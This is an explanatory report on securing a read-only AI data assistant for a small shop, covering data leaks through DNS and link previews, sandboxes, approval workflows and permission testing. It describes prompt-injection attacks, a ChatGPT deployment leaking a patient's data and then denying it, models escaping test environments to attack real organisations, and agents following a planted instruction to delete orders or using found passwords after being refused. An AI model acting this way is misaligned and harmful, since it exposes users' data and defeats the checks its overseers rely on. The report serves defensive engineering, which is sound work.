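A company's firewall cannot block an assistant's web requests if the web tool runs on the vendor's servers. Ynetnews' *Israeli firm uncovers ChatGPT vulnerability that leaks data without a click* describes ShadowLeak, a flaw through which Deep Research could send users' data directly from OpenAI's servers, leaving no visible signs on the user's network. OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that it had fixed the flaw. A company that uses a hosted assistant therefore has to turn off web access in the vendor's settings.

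### Name lookups

Data can leave through the Domain Name System (DNS) even when web requests are blocked. Before a program connects to a website, it usually looks up the site's numeric address in DNS. The lookup can pass through several servers until it reaches one that the domain's owner controls. If the program includes private data in the name it looks up, the owner receives the data.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reported this flaw in the environment where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access but left name lookups available. In a demonstration, a customised version of ChatGPT acting as a personal doctor received a patient's laboratory results, then sent the patient's name and its own medical assessment to the researchers' server. The user received no warning, and when they asked, ChatGPT said the data had not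 gone anywhere. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

Amazon had the same problem with a service that runs code for AI agents. According to *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026), by the security company BeyondTrust, Amazon originally advertised the service's sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust reported in September 2025 that name lookups still worked. Amazon deployed a fix in November, withdrew it, and decided in December to change the documentation instead, explaining that the service needed name lookups to reach Amazon's file storage. Amazon closed the route a month after BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026.

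If the shop's code needs no network, the shop can turn off name lookups. If the code has to reach an internal service, the shop can run a lookup server that handles only approved internal names and never forwards lookups to the internet. Permissions still matter inside a sandbox. A default role in Amazon's starter kit gave the code read access to every storage folder and stored password in the customer's account, so a leak could have included far more than the data the code was meant to analyse.

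### Shared channels and logs

Many companies put their assistant in a chat application. Slack and Discord automatically fetch links in messages to show a title and a preview image. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, warns that if an assistant posts a link whose address contains private data, fetching the preview can send that data to an attacker without anyone clicking the link. PromptArmor, an AI security company, describes the same problem in Telegram. Programs that post to Slack can turn off previews for their messages, and the shop's assistant should do so.

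Turning off previews does not control who reads the message, so the assistant should send answers privately by default or link to a page that checks each reader's permissions, as OpenAI's data agent does.

Isolated sessions can also leak data to each other through a shared service. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that ChatGPT's code environments for different accounts could not contact one another, but they all downloaded software from the same internal service. Through that service, they could attach notes to software packages and read notes from other accounts. In Check Point's demonstration, one account's planted instructions led ChatGPT to retrieve email data from another user's connected Gmail account and leave it where the attacker's session could collect it. OpenAI has since retired the service. The leak resembles Lampson's example of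 a file that one program writes and another reads later. To prevent such leaks, each environment needs a read-only copy of the software packages or a service that keeps different users' data apart.

Logs can leak data, which is easy to overlook because the shop creates them for security. If the tool server records every query and its full result, the logs will eventually contain most of the customer messages the assistant has read. An engineer who can't query the tickets table may be able to search the logs instead, and if the shop sends its logs to an outside monitoring company, that company receives the messages too. For routine monitoring, the shop can record only who asked, which query ran and how many rows it returned. It still needs some full records to investigate attacks, but it can store those separately for a short time and let only investigators read them. Even the routine logs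 need protection, because a query may contain a customer's name.

### A sandbox for generated code

Some questions need more than SQL. If the analyst asks for a chart of refund complaints by week, with unusual weeks highlighted, the model may write a Python program. Since a planted ticket can influence that program, the shop has to treat it as code from a stranger. The tool server can run it safely in five steps:

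1. Run the database query under the analyst's role and save the result to a file.
2. Start a fresh sandbox that contains the necessary software libraries and a copy of the file, with no network connection, database login or other keys.
3. Run the program, with limits on its time and memory.
4. Collect a single output in an agreed format, such as an image of the chart.
5. Delete the sandbox and everything in it.

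Because the data is a copy, a faulty program can't damage the original. A fresh sandbox for each run meets Lampson's requirement that a confined program keep no memory between runs, so a program that processes northern tickets cannot leave them for the next employee's program to find. The output format matters because a chart delivered as a web page could make the browser load an outside image, which an ordinary image file made of pixels can't do.

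Without a network connection, the program cannot download missing libraries, so the shop has to install them in advance. Some analyses will fail until someone adds a library. Loading libraries in advance can also save time. *Readie* (2026) describes a system that starts each sandbox from a saved copy of memory with libraries already loaded, which reduced both start-up time and total running time in tests on 15,000 scripts. It warns that sharing live memory between requests can weaken their isolation from each other. Preinstalled libraries also carry some risk because outsiders wrote them. BeyondTrust counted more than 270 in Amazon's service. A single compromised library could try to send data out, but it would have no connection to use in the shop's sandbox.

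### Containers and virtual machines

The sandbox can be a container or a virtual machine. A container is a group of programs with restricted access to the rest of the computer. It shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, with every other container on the machine. A program that exploits a flaw in that kernel could escape the container and reach other users' data. A virtual machine has its own kernel and simulated hardware, so a program that takes over its kernel still has to escape the virtual machine.

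MicroVMs start faster than ordinary virtual machines because they leave out most of the simulated hardware. *Tracekit Box* puts the start-up time of Firecracker, a common microVM system, in the low hundreds of milliseconds, fast enough to give every job its own machine. *Tide* (2026) reports that hosted agent platforms now prefer microVMs because the platforms run many customers' agents on the same computers.

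Containers take few computing resources to run. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) measured about 50 megabytes of memory for an idle container and 200 at peak, so 512 of them used only 5% of a large server's memory. gVisor strengthens containers by putting another layer of software between them and the host's kernel. In a healthcare deployment, *Caging the Agents* (2026) found that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads take 20% to 40% longer. Users would hardly have noticed these delays, because the model itself took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond.

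*Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs can be excessive for a Python program that runs for only 50 milliseconds. It proposes a lighter sandbox that uses restrictions built into Linux and is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds. The faster start matters to a company that runs thousands of short programs a minute. The shop's analyst already waits a few seconds for the model, so the stronger barrier is worth another fifth of a second.

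The barriers can also be combined. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) tested whether models could break out of containers, and placed each container inside a virtual machine in case they succeeded. But neither a container nor a virtual machine blocks network traffic by itself. Data could still leave Amazon's service through name lookups, even though the service ran code in Firecracker microVMs.

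### Closed test environments that were open to the internet

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had to break into a fictional company's computer and find hidden text. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the test environments were connected to it.

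Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traced the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which had built the tests. Neither company knew the connection was open until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped once it realised the target was real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and then scanned about 481 million transcripts without finding any others of similar or greater severity.

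These models were very different from a read-only assistant. Anthropic had instructed them to attack a target and had removed the safeguards that normally block such attacks. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure, because the models had received false information. By September, it had concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and dismissed evidence that the systems were real. However, it believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

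Telling the models they had no internet access did not restrict them, and it gave them a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that no connection exists, and to verify the isolation before every evaluation. By default, the only outside connection should be to the model itself, with the access keys stored outside the sandbox.

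A connection left open on purpose can also be exploited. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment whose only permitted connection was to an internal service for installing software. The models found an unknown flaw in that service, used it to reach the internet, and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In its later technical report, OpenAI says it moved this kind of research into microVMs, at first blocked all outgoing connections, and eventually removed the software service from that environment. OpenAI also warns that several unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can together open a gap in a once-secure network.

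The shop therefore needs to check its sandbox's connections after every change to the network, rather than rely on the documentation or the system prompt. A test program can try to load a web page, look up an outside domain name and download a software package. The shop should run its own server outside the network and check whether any request reaches it, because an error message inside the sandbox does not prove that the attempt failed. When BeyondTrust first tested Amazon's sandbox, the command appeared to fail, but the name lookup had already reached the researchers' server.

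## How an answer turns into an action

Even if no data leaves the shop, the assistant's answers go to people and programs that can make changes. The assistant can't alter an order, but a manager can stop selling a kettle because of what the assistant wrote. The ban on writing means that a person or another program has to make any change, but it doesn't ensure that the change is a good idea.

### Four routes from answer to change

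Most often, a person reads the answer and makes a decision. For example, the analyst reports that one kettle drew the most refund complaints, and the purchasing manager cancels the next delivery. No software checks this step, so the shop discovers a wrong count only if somebody doubts it.

A person can also run code that the assistant wrote. Suppose a developer with write access asks why 12 returned kettles still have the status "delivered". The assistant can't change the records, so it suggests an `UPDATE` statement. The developer pastes it into their own database console, where it runs with the developer's permissions and none of the assistant's limits. If the statement names the product but omits the 12 order numbers, it marks every kettle the shop has sold as returned. The developer can guard against this by running the statement inside a transaction and committing only if the database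 reports 12 changed rows.

Sometimes a program acts on the answer without anyone reading it. A nightly script could ask the assistant which products have unusually many complaints and hide those products from the storefront. The script holds the write permission, but the assistant's answer determines which products it hides. A competitor who filed 30 false complaints could then take a product off sale overnight. The script should treat the answer as untrusted input. It could accept only product numbers from the shop's catalogue and hide at most one product a night without a person's approval.

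Another agent can act on the answer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finances, email and contracts. Other agents gradually come to rely on its outputs. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in its workflow gains all of the agent's access, and can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted identity carried out every action.

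The shop might have a reordering agent that reads the assistant's summaries and buys stock. This agent processes free text, unlike a script that accepts only product numbers, so an instruction copied from a ticket into a summary could reach a model that can spend money. The shop has to assess the two agents as one system with write access.

### Corrections that other people inherit

Company-wide memories like those in OpenAI's data agent can pass one user's mistake on to everyone, but they also save a lot of time. Xu and colleagues report that the agent took 82 seconds to answer a question about daily users of ChatGPT's image generator with memory, but was still working after 22 minutes without it. In another case, the agent could not find the right filter for an experiment until someone had saved it to memory.

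At the shop, the analyst might tell the assistant that exchange requests do not count as refund complaints. This may be right for the analyst's report. But if the assistant saves the rule for everyone, the finance department's count also falls and nobody there knows why, even though exchanges cost the shop money. An attacker could cause the same problem deliberately by planting a ticket that gets the model to suggest a false correction, which a busy analyst then accepts.

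The shop should therefore save corrections only for the user who made them, unless the person responsible for the definition approves wider use. Each answer should list the saved corrections it relied on, so finance can find out why its figure fell.

### How often the answers are wrong

Scores on the best-known tests suggest that models have almost mastered turning questions into SQL. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on Spider 2.0-Snow, a test based on large databases, rose from 23.8% at its release to 96.7% by September 2026. On BIRD, another common test, the best system scored 82.4% and humans scored 93.0%.

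However, these scores depend on answer keys that contain many errors. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) had SQL experts check the keys with help from an AI agent. They found errors in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries, and in 52.8% of a 498-question subset of BIRD. One annotator had swapped latitude and longitude. After the researchers corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions, one system's score rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh to first among the 16 they tested. Spider's maintainers have updated their reference queries since the audited version, so the current ones may be better.

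A high score on one test may also be a poor guide to performance on harder work. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 86.6% on the original Spider test but 10.1% on its successor.

The accuracy of an assistant's answers depends heavily on what it knows about the company. For *SynthCorp*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) generated seven simulated company data collections and 256 questions about them. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 54.6% of the questions correctly when it had only the database's table and column definitions. Adding the single most relevant document raised this to 71.2%, and letting the model explore all the files raised it to 88.8%. In the simulated bank, for example, "net deposit inflow" excluded loans and interest, a rule that appeared only in a codebook.

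*EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores on 1,066 questions drawn from real business use. The best system, Claude Code running the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 15.9% correctly with company documents and 21.4% with only the relevant rules. Newer models would probably do better. Human experts also found the documents hard to use. On a sample of 212 questions, they scored 46.2% with the full documents and 84.0% with the relevant rules. By contrast, 93% of the SynthCorp documents contained fragments of SQL that a model could copy. The shop's results will probably depend heavily on how clearly its definitions are written down.

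*Argo-Bench* comes closest to measuring what happens when a company acts on an answer. Tomitsuka and colleagues, who work for the data-agent company TextQL, simulated a food delivery business with 81 million orders. Agents had to ban fraudulent accounts, forecast costs or allocate budgets, and the simulator calculated the consequences. The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8% of the 210 tasks and scored an average of 59.5 out of 100.

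In one task, agents had to decide where to cut $9.6 million from courier bonuses. GPT-6 Astra used sound statistics to find where bonuses bought the fewest extra courier hours. But the company paid bonuses mainly to avoid more expensive surge pay, so the plan lost $86,281. Cutting all bonuses equally would have saved about $400,000. Claude Opus 5.5's plan took surge pay into account and saved $3.09 million. A manager who checked only GPT-6 Astra's calculations might well have approved its plan.

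The models were also overconfident. The ranges they gave should have contained the true value 80% of the time, but did so only 44.8% of the time. OpenAI has seen a similar problem in its data agent. Emma Tang told VentureBeat that the agent tends to settle on a table and start its analysis too soon.

Repeating a question can reveal some of these errors. In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked an online marketplace's internal agent 50 business questions three times each. On 41 of the questions, the stronger of two model configurations changed its tables or its interpretation of the question between runs. On the finance questions, half of its answers used a table other than the company's official source. One answer about revenue was within about 0.3% of the right figure despite using the wrong table, so comparing the totals would not have revealed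 the mistake. Repeating a question would also miss an error that the agent makes every time.

### Whether people notice

*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) compared people who wrote SQL by hand with people who could edit queries written by a model. The first group got 64% of the queries right, and the second got 46%. With only 20 participants, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and the study graded answers against BIRD's unreliable answer keys. Still, there was no sign that knowing SQL was enough to make up for the model's errors.

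Many of the shop's employees don't know SQL. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) gave marketing and sales professionals AI analyses of marketing data, with explanations in ordinary language. The researchers repeatedly warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and asked them to look for errors. Participants still frequently missed serious flaws, many of which required no technical knowledge to spot.

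Without such prompting, people may hardly check. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), novices made charts with ChatGPT. Several said they did not fully trust it, but the researchers saw only three attempts to verify the data. Participants mostly investigated when a chart looked wrong, so they would be unlikely to notice if a normal-looking chart left out one supplier's toasters.

*EduPanel* (2026) measured how often experts caught errors that researchers had planted in an AI's assessments of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. Larger errors were easier to spot, but even when the AI's rating was four points off, the experts caught only 55%. They also rarely changed their own ratings after disagreeing with the AI. Judging a lesson is very different from checking a refund, so these rates may not apply to the shop, but they are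 a reason not to assume that a qualified reviewer will catch most errors.

### From an answer to a proposal

The shop can make a reviewer's job easier by having the assistant draft a specific change as a proposal, a structured request that only another identity can approve and carry out.

Suppose 40 northern customers report that their new kettle's lid does not close. An employee in customer service asks the assistant to prepare their refunds. The assistant drafts one proposal with 40 items. With just the first item, it looks like this:

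```json
{
  "action": "refund",
  "reason": "faulty_item",
  "items": [
    {"order_id": 70412, "amount": "40.00", "ticket_id": 90118}
  ]
}
```

The refunds then go through five steps:

1. **Draft.** The model fills in the fields, and the tool server stores the proposal in a separate table. The server adds the employee's name from their login, so the model can't choose whose request it is. Saving a draft is technically a write, but it changes no order and moves no money.
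2. **Check.** Ordinary software confirms that each order exists, belongs to the employee's region, appears only once and has not already received a refund. No refund may exceed what the customer paid. The shop also limits a proposal to 50 orders and 2,000 euros. These 40 refunds come to 1,600 euros.
3. **Review.** A team leader sees the 40 affected orders, with the price, any earlier refund, the proposed amount and a link to the ticket. The software takes the order details directly from the database, so an error in the model's summary can't hide an error in the proposal.
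4. **Approve.** The team leader approves this exact list. If anyone changes an amount or adds an order, the approval no longer applies. It also expires at the end of the day.
5. **Execute.** A service account that can only issue refunds repeats the checks, because someone may have refunded an order in the meantime. It gives each payment a unique number, so that a retry after a network failure does not pay a customer twice.

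A planted ticket can still influence the draft. For example, it might lead the model to include the attacker's own order even though its lid is fine. But the attacker can't get back more than they paid, and the team leader can open the ticket. The fields also leave no room for an instruction to the software that issues the refunds.

Neither the checks nor the team leader is likely to notice a missing customer. If 41 people reported the fault and one is missing, the review page shows 40 plausible refunds. To catch the omission, the shop needs a separate count, such as the number of tickets that customer service has labelled with this fault.

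### Separation of duty

This arrangement follows an old accounting principle called separation of duty, under which no one person can carry out every step of a sensitive transaction. David Clark and David Wilson applied it to computer security in their 1987 paper *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that businesses often care more about preventing fraud and error than keeping secrets. In their example, different people authorise a purchase, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorise payment. An employee who invents a purchase needs help from the others to get paid for it.

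Clark and Wilson combined this with the well-formed transaction, which lets users change data only through programs that keep it consistent. The shop's refund procedure is one such program. Clark and Wilson also proposed that anyone who can create or certify such a program should not be able to run it on live data. The developer who writes the shop's refund limits should therefore not approve refunds.

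The agencies apply the same principle to AI. They recommend separate roles for agents, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. They also suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person approve high-stakes actions as well.

Separation of duty works because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake or agree to the same fraud. But two agents can both fail without colluding, especially if they run the same model and process the same hostile ticket. A person who reads only the assistant's summary is not a fully independent check either. At the shop, the fixed limits and the order details from the database are more independent checks than a second model would be.

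### When approval becomes routine

A common objection is that people stop paying attention once they have approved enough requests, and Supabase warns its customers about this. A rough calculation with *EduPanel*'s rates shows how it could happen. If two of the 40 proposed refunds are wrong, a reviewer who catches 44% of errors finds 0.88 of them on average. If the reviewer also objects to 10% of the 38 correct refunds, that adds 3.8 false alarms, so about four in five objections are mistaken. A reviewer who keeps holding up legitimate refunds may soon object less.

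The evidence on whether asking users for approval helps is mixed. In Yan's study, approving each action separately worked better than setting rules in advance. But participants whose rules required the agent to ask still approved most of the actions that overreached. The study also covered only one simulated day, so it could not measure how attention changes after months of approvals.

One response is to group decisions, so that a reviewer approves 40 refunds together instead of one at a time and can compare them. A refund of 400 euros stands out in a list of 40-euro refunds. However, a long list can hide a mistake that looks ordinary. The software can put unusual items first, such as a customer's third refund this year.

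Risk thresholds also reduce the number of approval requests. The shop could approve refunds below 20 euros automatically and ask a person about the rest. An attacker could then make many small claims, so the shop also needs daily limits on automatic refunds, both per customer and in total. The agencies recommend classifying actions by their likely impact and how easy they are to reverse. They add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval.

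Making changes reversible gives people more time to notice mistakes. The shop could hold approved refunds until the next morning and let any team leader cancel them, much as Railway now delays deletions. Customers would wait a day longer, but a shop can rarely recover a mistaken refund once the money has left. Some harm is difficult to reverse at any stage. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it. In response, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to keep a person involved in reviewing and approving what agents do.

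With these measures, fewer decisions need careful attention, but the shop should still test whether reviewers check those carefully. It could occasionally add a false refund, which the software would never pay, to a proposal and record how often reviewers catch it.

### What a ban on writing costs

If the assistant can only answer questions, someone has to make every change by hand. At two minutes each, the 40 refunds take 80 minutes. The ban on actions prevents the assistant from making a wrong change, but an employee who copies order numbers for that long can make mistakes too.

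A read-only limit may also tempt staff to work around it. An employee who is tired of copying could give the assistant their own login, or connect another AI tool with an administrator's key. That assistant or tool would then have far more access than the shop would have approved, and the shop might not know. None of the studies here measures how often this happens. But many tool servers' instructions specify more database access than the server needs, so the easiest way to add a tool may also be the riskiest.

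CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency and one of the six agencies, released their guidance on 1 May. It advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". It also suggests considering simpler solutions, including eliminating low-value repetitive work. Until security practices mature, the agencies want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency.

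The agencies recommend starting with limited access, gradually allowing more autonomy if tests go well, and reducing it again after failures, rather than banning write access altogether. They also explain how to approve high-impact actions, although such actions hardly fit their advice to stick to low-risk tasks. Banning write access would not be enough to follow that advice, because the shop's assistant would still read sensitive information that customers write about their homes and payments.

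A narrow, well-defined write permission can save work while keeping the possible damage low. Suppose the shop lets the assistant issue up to 10 refunds a day, each of no more than 20 euros. If the refund procedure enforces both limits, these refunds can cost at most 200 euros a day, however badly the model fails. The shop can compare that maximum with the time its staff would save, but it can't make such an estimate for an assistant with an administrator's password.

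A narrow write permission can still leak data. If the model can choose any refund amount up to 20 euros, it has 2,000 possible amounts in whole cents, enough to encode three digits of a customer's door code. An attacker who received the refund could read the digits from a bank statement. The refund procedure should therefore take the amount from the order. For the same reason, a narrow write permission should not let the assistant send free text to customers.

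Permissions also tend to grow. In the agencies' procurement example, the organisation reviewed the agent's access only at first deployment. The shop should give each narrow permission an expiry date, so that someone has to justify renewing it.

Proposals are a sensible way to decide which writes to allow. If reviewers approve nearly all of the assistant's small refunds unchanged, the proposals may be reliable, or the reviewers may have stopped checking. To find out, the shop should have someone else examine a random sample without seeing the reviewers' decisions. If 1% of the proposals were wrong, a careful check of 300 would find no errors only about 5% of the time, so finding none would be good evidence that fewer than 1% are wrong, at least for the kinds of refund in the sample. The shop should still keep the daily limit, because the sample would provide little evidence about an attacker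 who starts opening tickets after the human check is removed.

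## Testing what a read-only configuration really allows

A database role, several views, a tool server, a sandbox and a refund procedure each set some of the limits on the shop's assistant. A mistake in any of them can give the assistant more access than intended, and nobody will notice while employees ask only harmless questions. To find such mistakes, the shop has to attempt the things its limits should prevent.

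### Scripted mistakes in four databases

Kaya and colleagues, who compared the three deletion incidents from 2025 and 2026, also tested what determines the damage when an agent makes a mistake in a database. They built a database for an invented shop, with customers, orders, payments and support notes, and made every fiftieth record a marker row. After each trial, software checked whether any marker rows had disappeared or changed without good reason. They counted a loss as permanent if the database's own recovery methods could not undo it.

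The first half of the experiment involved no model. Scripts made 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table or updating every row in place of a few, in PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. The researchers compared five arrangements of permissions:

- the default login, which usually has administrator rights;
- a restricted login based on the vendor's advice about least privilege;
- a simple filter that blocks dangerous-looking statements;
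- a stronger filter of the same kind;
- the restricted login combined with the stronger filter.

They also ran the mistakes with and without the minimum backup that each vendor documents. With the default login and no backup, 17 of 21 mistakes caused permanent loss in PostgreSQL, 18 of 21 in both MySQL and MariaDB, and 15 of 17 in SQLite. With the backup, no mistake caused permanent loss. This shows that the vendors' instructions work, but real recoveries are harder. In the tests, each backup was made just before the mistake, and no customer placed an order in between. One mistake also created a new administrator account, which remained after the recovery in MySQL and MariaDB, so a shop that restores its tables after an incident should also check its list of accounts.

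The restricted login blocked 62% of the mistakes in each of the three systems that have user accounts. It blocked every attempt to delete a table or change its structure, but only 3 of the 12 mass deletions and none of the 6 mass updates. The login could still insert, update and delete rows because the vendors' advice is meant for applications that have to write. The stronger filter blocked all 6 mass updates and half of the mass deletions. However, the researchers wrote the filter and the list of mistakes in the same week, and the filter missed every mistake they had deliberately disguised.

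None of the five arrangements was read-only. SQLite can open a database in read-only mode, but the researchers did not test that mode. The experiment therefore does not measure how well a role with only `SELECT` permission, like the shop's, protects data.

### Agents in nine databases

In the second half, AI agents worked in nine database systems, for a total of 9,468 trials. The six open models were small enough to run on one laptop. They received ordinary requests, such as freeing disk space or cleaning up a test area, and had either the default or the restricted login. There was no prepared backup. The main comparison covers four of the models and 432 trials for each combination of system and login:

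| Database system | Any permanent loss, default login | Any permanent loss, restricted login | Original records lost, default login | Original records lost, restricted login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | No user accounts | 6.2% | No user accounts |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
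| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |

The two columns for any permanent loss also count the loss of a backup copy of the orders table, which the researchers had stored next to the original. Of the 392 trials with permanent loss under the default login, 215 lost only this copy. In 154 of those, the request had listed the tables to keep and told the agent to remove everything else. The list left out the backup, so the agent was following its instructions when it removed the copy.

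The restricted login cut losses in PostgreSQL by more than half if the copy counts, but made no difference if only original records count, because most losses of original records came from deletions that the login allowed. It helped much more in Valkey and Kafka, where it blocked the commands behind nearly all the losses. Cassandra did well even with the default login because it saves a copy of a table before emptying or deleting it.

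Kaya and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank databases. The 432 trials repeated about a dozen basic tasks, so they provide much less independent evidence than 432 different tasks would. In Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, none of the four models completed even half of the simplest tasks, and some data may have survived because the agent could not write a working command. The researchers added the count of original records after seeing the first results. They disclosed that they develop a database tool that relies on the database's own read-only features, and they have published all the trial records.

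### Deletions during requests for information

Four of the tasks only asked for information, so a read-only assistant should be able to handle them. In one, the agent learned of a freeze on changes and had to count the cancelled orders. The four main models wrote no data in any of 612 trials. In two simple reading tasks, a single trial ended with missing data, but none of the agent's commands could have caused this. The researchers suspect that the test server restarted.

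In the fourth task, agents had to summarize the five latest support notes. One note contained an instruction for automated assistants to delete every cancelled order first and not mention it. Protected rows disappeared or changed in 52 of 324 trials with the default login and in 36 of 288 with the restricted one. Agents that read the note followed the instruction 35% to 48% of the time in PostgreSQL, MySQL, SQLite and ClickHouse.

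This is very close to the shop's planted ticket. A role with only `SELECT` permission would have refused the deletion.

### What agents do after a refusal

The researchers also put an administrator's name and password in a table that agents could read, to see whether an agent with the restricted login would use them. One task, designed for this test, asked the agent to remove an old log that its login did not allow it to delete. The agents never came across the password in that task, but in 127 of 288 trials they tried to log in under names they had guessed, such as "admin" or "root". The databases refused every attempt.

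Agents did find the password during other tasks. It appeared in an agent's results in 106 of the 4,032 trials with the restricted login, and the agent used it in 24. Eighteen of these were trials of a single task, which asked for a change to a table's structure that the login could not make. Agents used the password in about 6% of that task's 288 trials, compared with less than 0.2% of all other trials. In one case, an agent used the password during a reading task without having been refused anything, although it changed no data.

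For a read-only assistant, every request for a change resembles that task, because its permissions don't allow the change. If employees often ask for changes, it may look for other credentials more often than the overall rate of 0.6%. The shop can reduce this risk by keeping passwords out of everything the assistant can read, and by having it propose any change it cannot make itself.

Much stronger models can behave the same way. Pogorelec reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Anthropic tested its models in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and the new Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

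These rates can't be compared directly with those of the small models, because the tasks and opportunities were different. But the drop from 39% to 3.1% between two versions of Mythos shows how much an update can change an assistant's behaviour when its permissions stay the same. Mythos 5.2's output also included remarks that it might be in a test more often than that of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The shop doesn't have this problem when it tests a database role, because PostgreSQL applies the same permissions however the model behaves.

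### Counting what a configuration can do

Names such as "read-only" and "planning mode" describe what a configuration is for, which may differ from what it allows. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, propose a way to measure the difference. It has three steps:

1. List outcomes that matter, such as deleting a file or reading a stored password.
2. For each outcome, find the smallest group of participants who can bring it about together. A participant can be a person or an AI agent.
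3. Calculate what share of the outcomes someone can bring about, and how many participants those outcomes require on average.

Let X be the full list of outcomes and R the outcomes that at least one group can bring about. For each outcome x in R, m(x) is the size of the smallest group that can do so. The two measures are:

System authority: v = |R| / |X|

Authority separation: m̄ = Σ m(x) / |R|, where the sum runs over the outcomes in R.

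For example, the shop could list ten outcomes for its assistant:

| Outcome | Smallest group | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Read northern orders | Assistant | 1 |
| Read northern tickets | Assistant | 1 |
| Read the staff handbook | Assistant | 1 |
| Save a refund proposal | Assistant | 1 |
| Pay a refund | Assistant and team leader | 2 |
| Change a definition for the whole company | Assistant and the definition's owner | 2 |
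| Read southern orders | None | – |
| Read customers' email addresses | None | – |
| Change the price of an order | None | – |
| Delete an order | None | – |

Six of the ten outcomes are possible, so v = 0.6. Their group sizes add up to 8, so m̄ = 8/6, or about 1.33.

Suppose a test shows that the tool server connects with an account that can read every region. The assistant can then read southern orders, so v rises to 0.7 and m̄ falls to 9/7, or about 1.29. If the test shows instead that the refund procedure pays without the team leader's approval, v stays at 0.6, but m̄ falls to 7/6, or about 1.17. The shop needs both measures because the second fault doesn't change v.

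Chen and colleagues applied the method to 13 configurations of three coding agents, using a list of 599 outcomes. The open-source agent OpenCode has a Build mode for ordinary work and a Plan mode that restricts file editing. The agent could bring about the same 537 outcomes on its own in both modes. Google's Gemini CLI also has a Plan mode, which allowed only 76 outcomes, compared with 552 in the default mode.

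Even so, there were 76 outcomes, and the researchers' figures for individual participants suggest that about 69 of them consist of reading something. A mode that prevents nearly all changes can therefore still expose confidential files.

OpenAI's Codex shows why the number of participants matters. Its Full Access mode allowed all 599 outcomes, only two more than the modes with a reviewer. But 279 outcomes that required both the agent and a reviewer in those modes required only the agent in Full Access, so the mean number of participants required per allowed outcome (m̄) fell from 1.467 to 1.

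The measures can understate what a configuration allows if the testers overlook a way to bring about an outcome. They count a reviewer as a full participant even if the reviewer approves everything without reading it. They also weight every outcome equally, so in the shop's example, reading the staff handbook counts as much as deleting an order. For a small company, the completed list is probably more useful than the averages, because it shows which outcome a fault has made possible.

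### What a risk rating can add

The list of outcomes does not show how likely each one is or how much it would hurt the shop. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for rating both and applies it to an invented business whose only developer runs a booking website and uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with full access to the production database.

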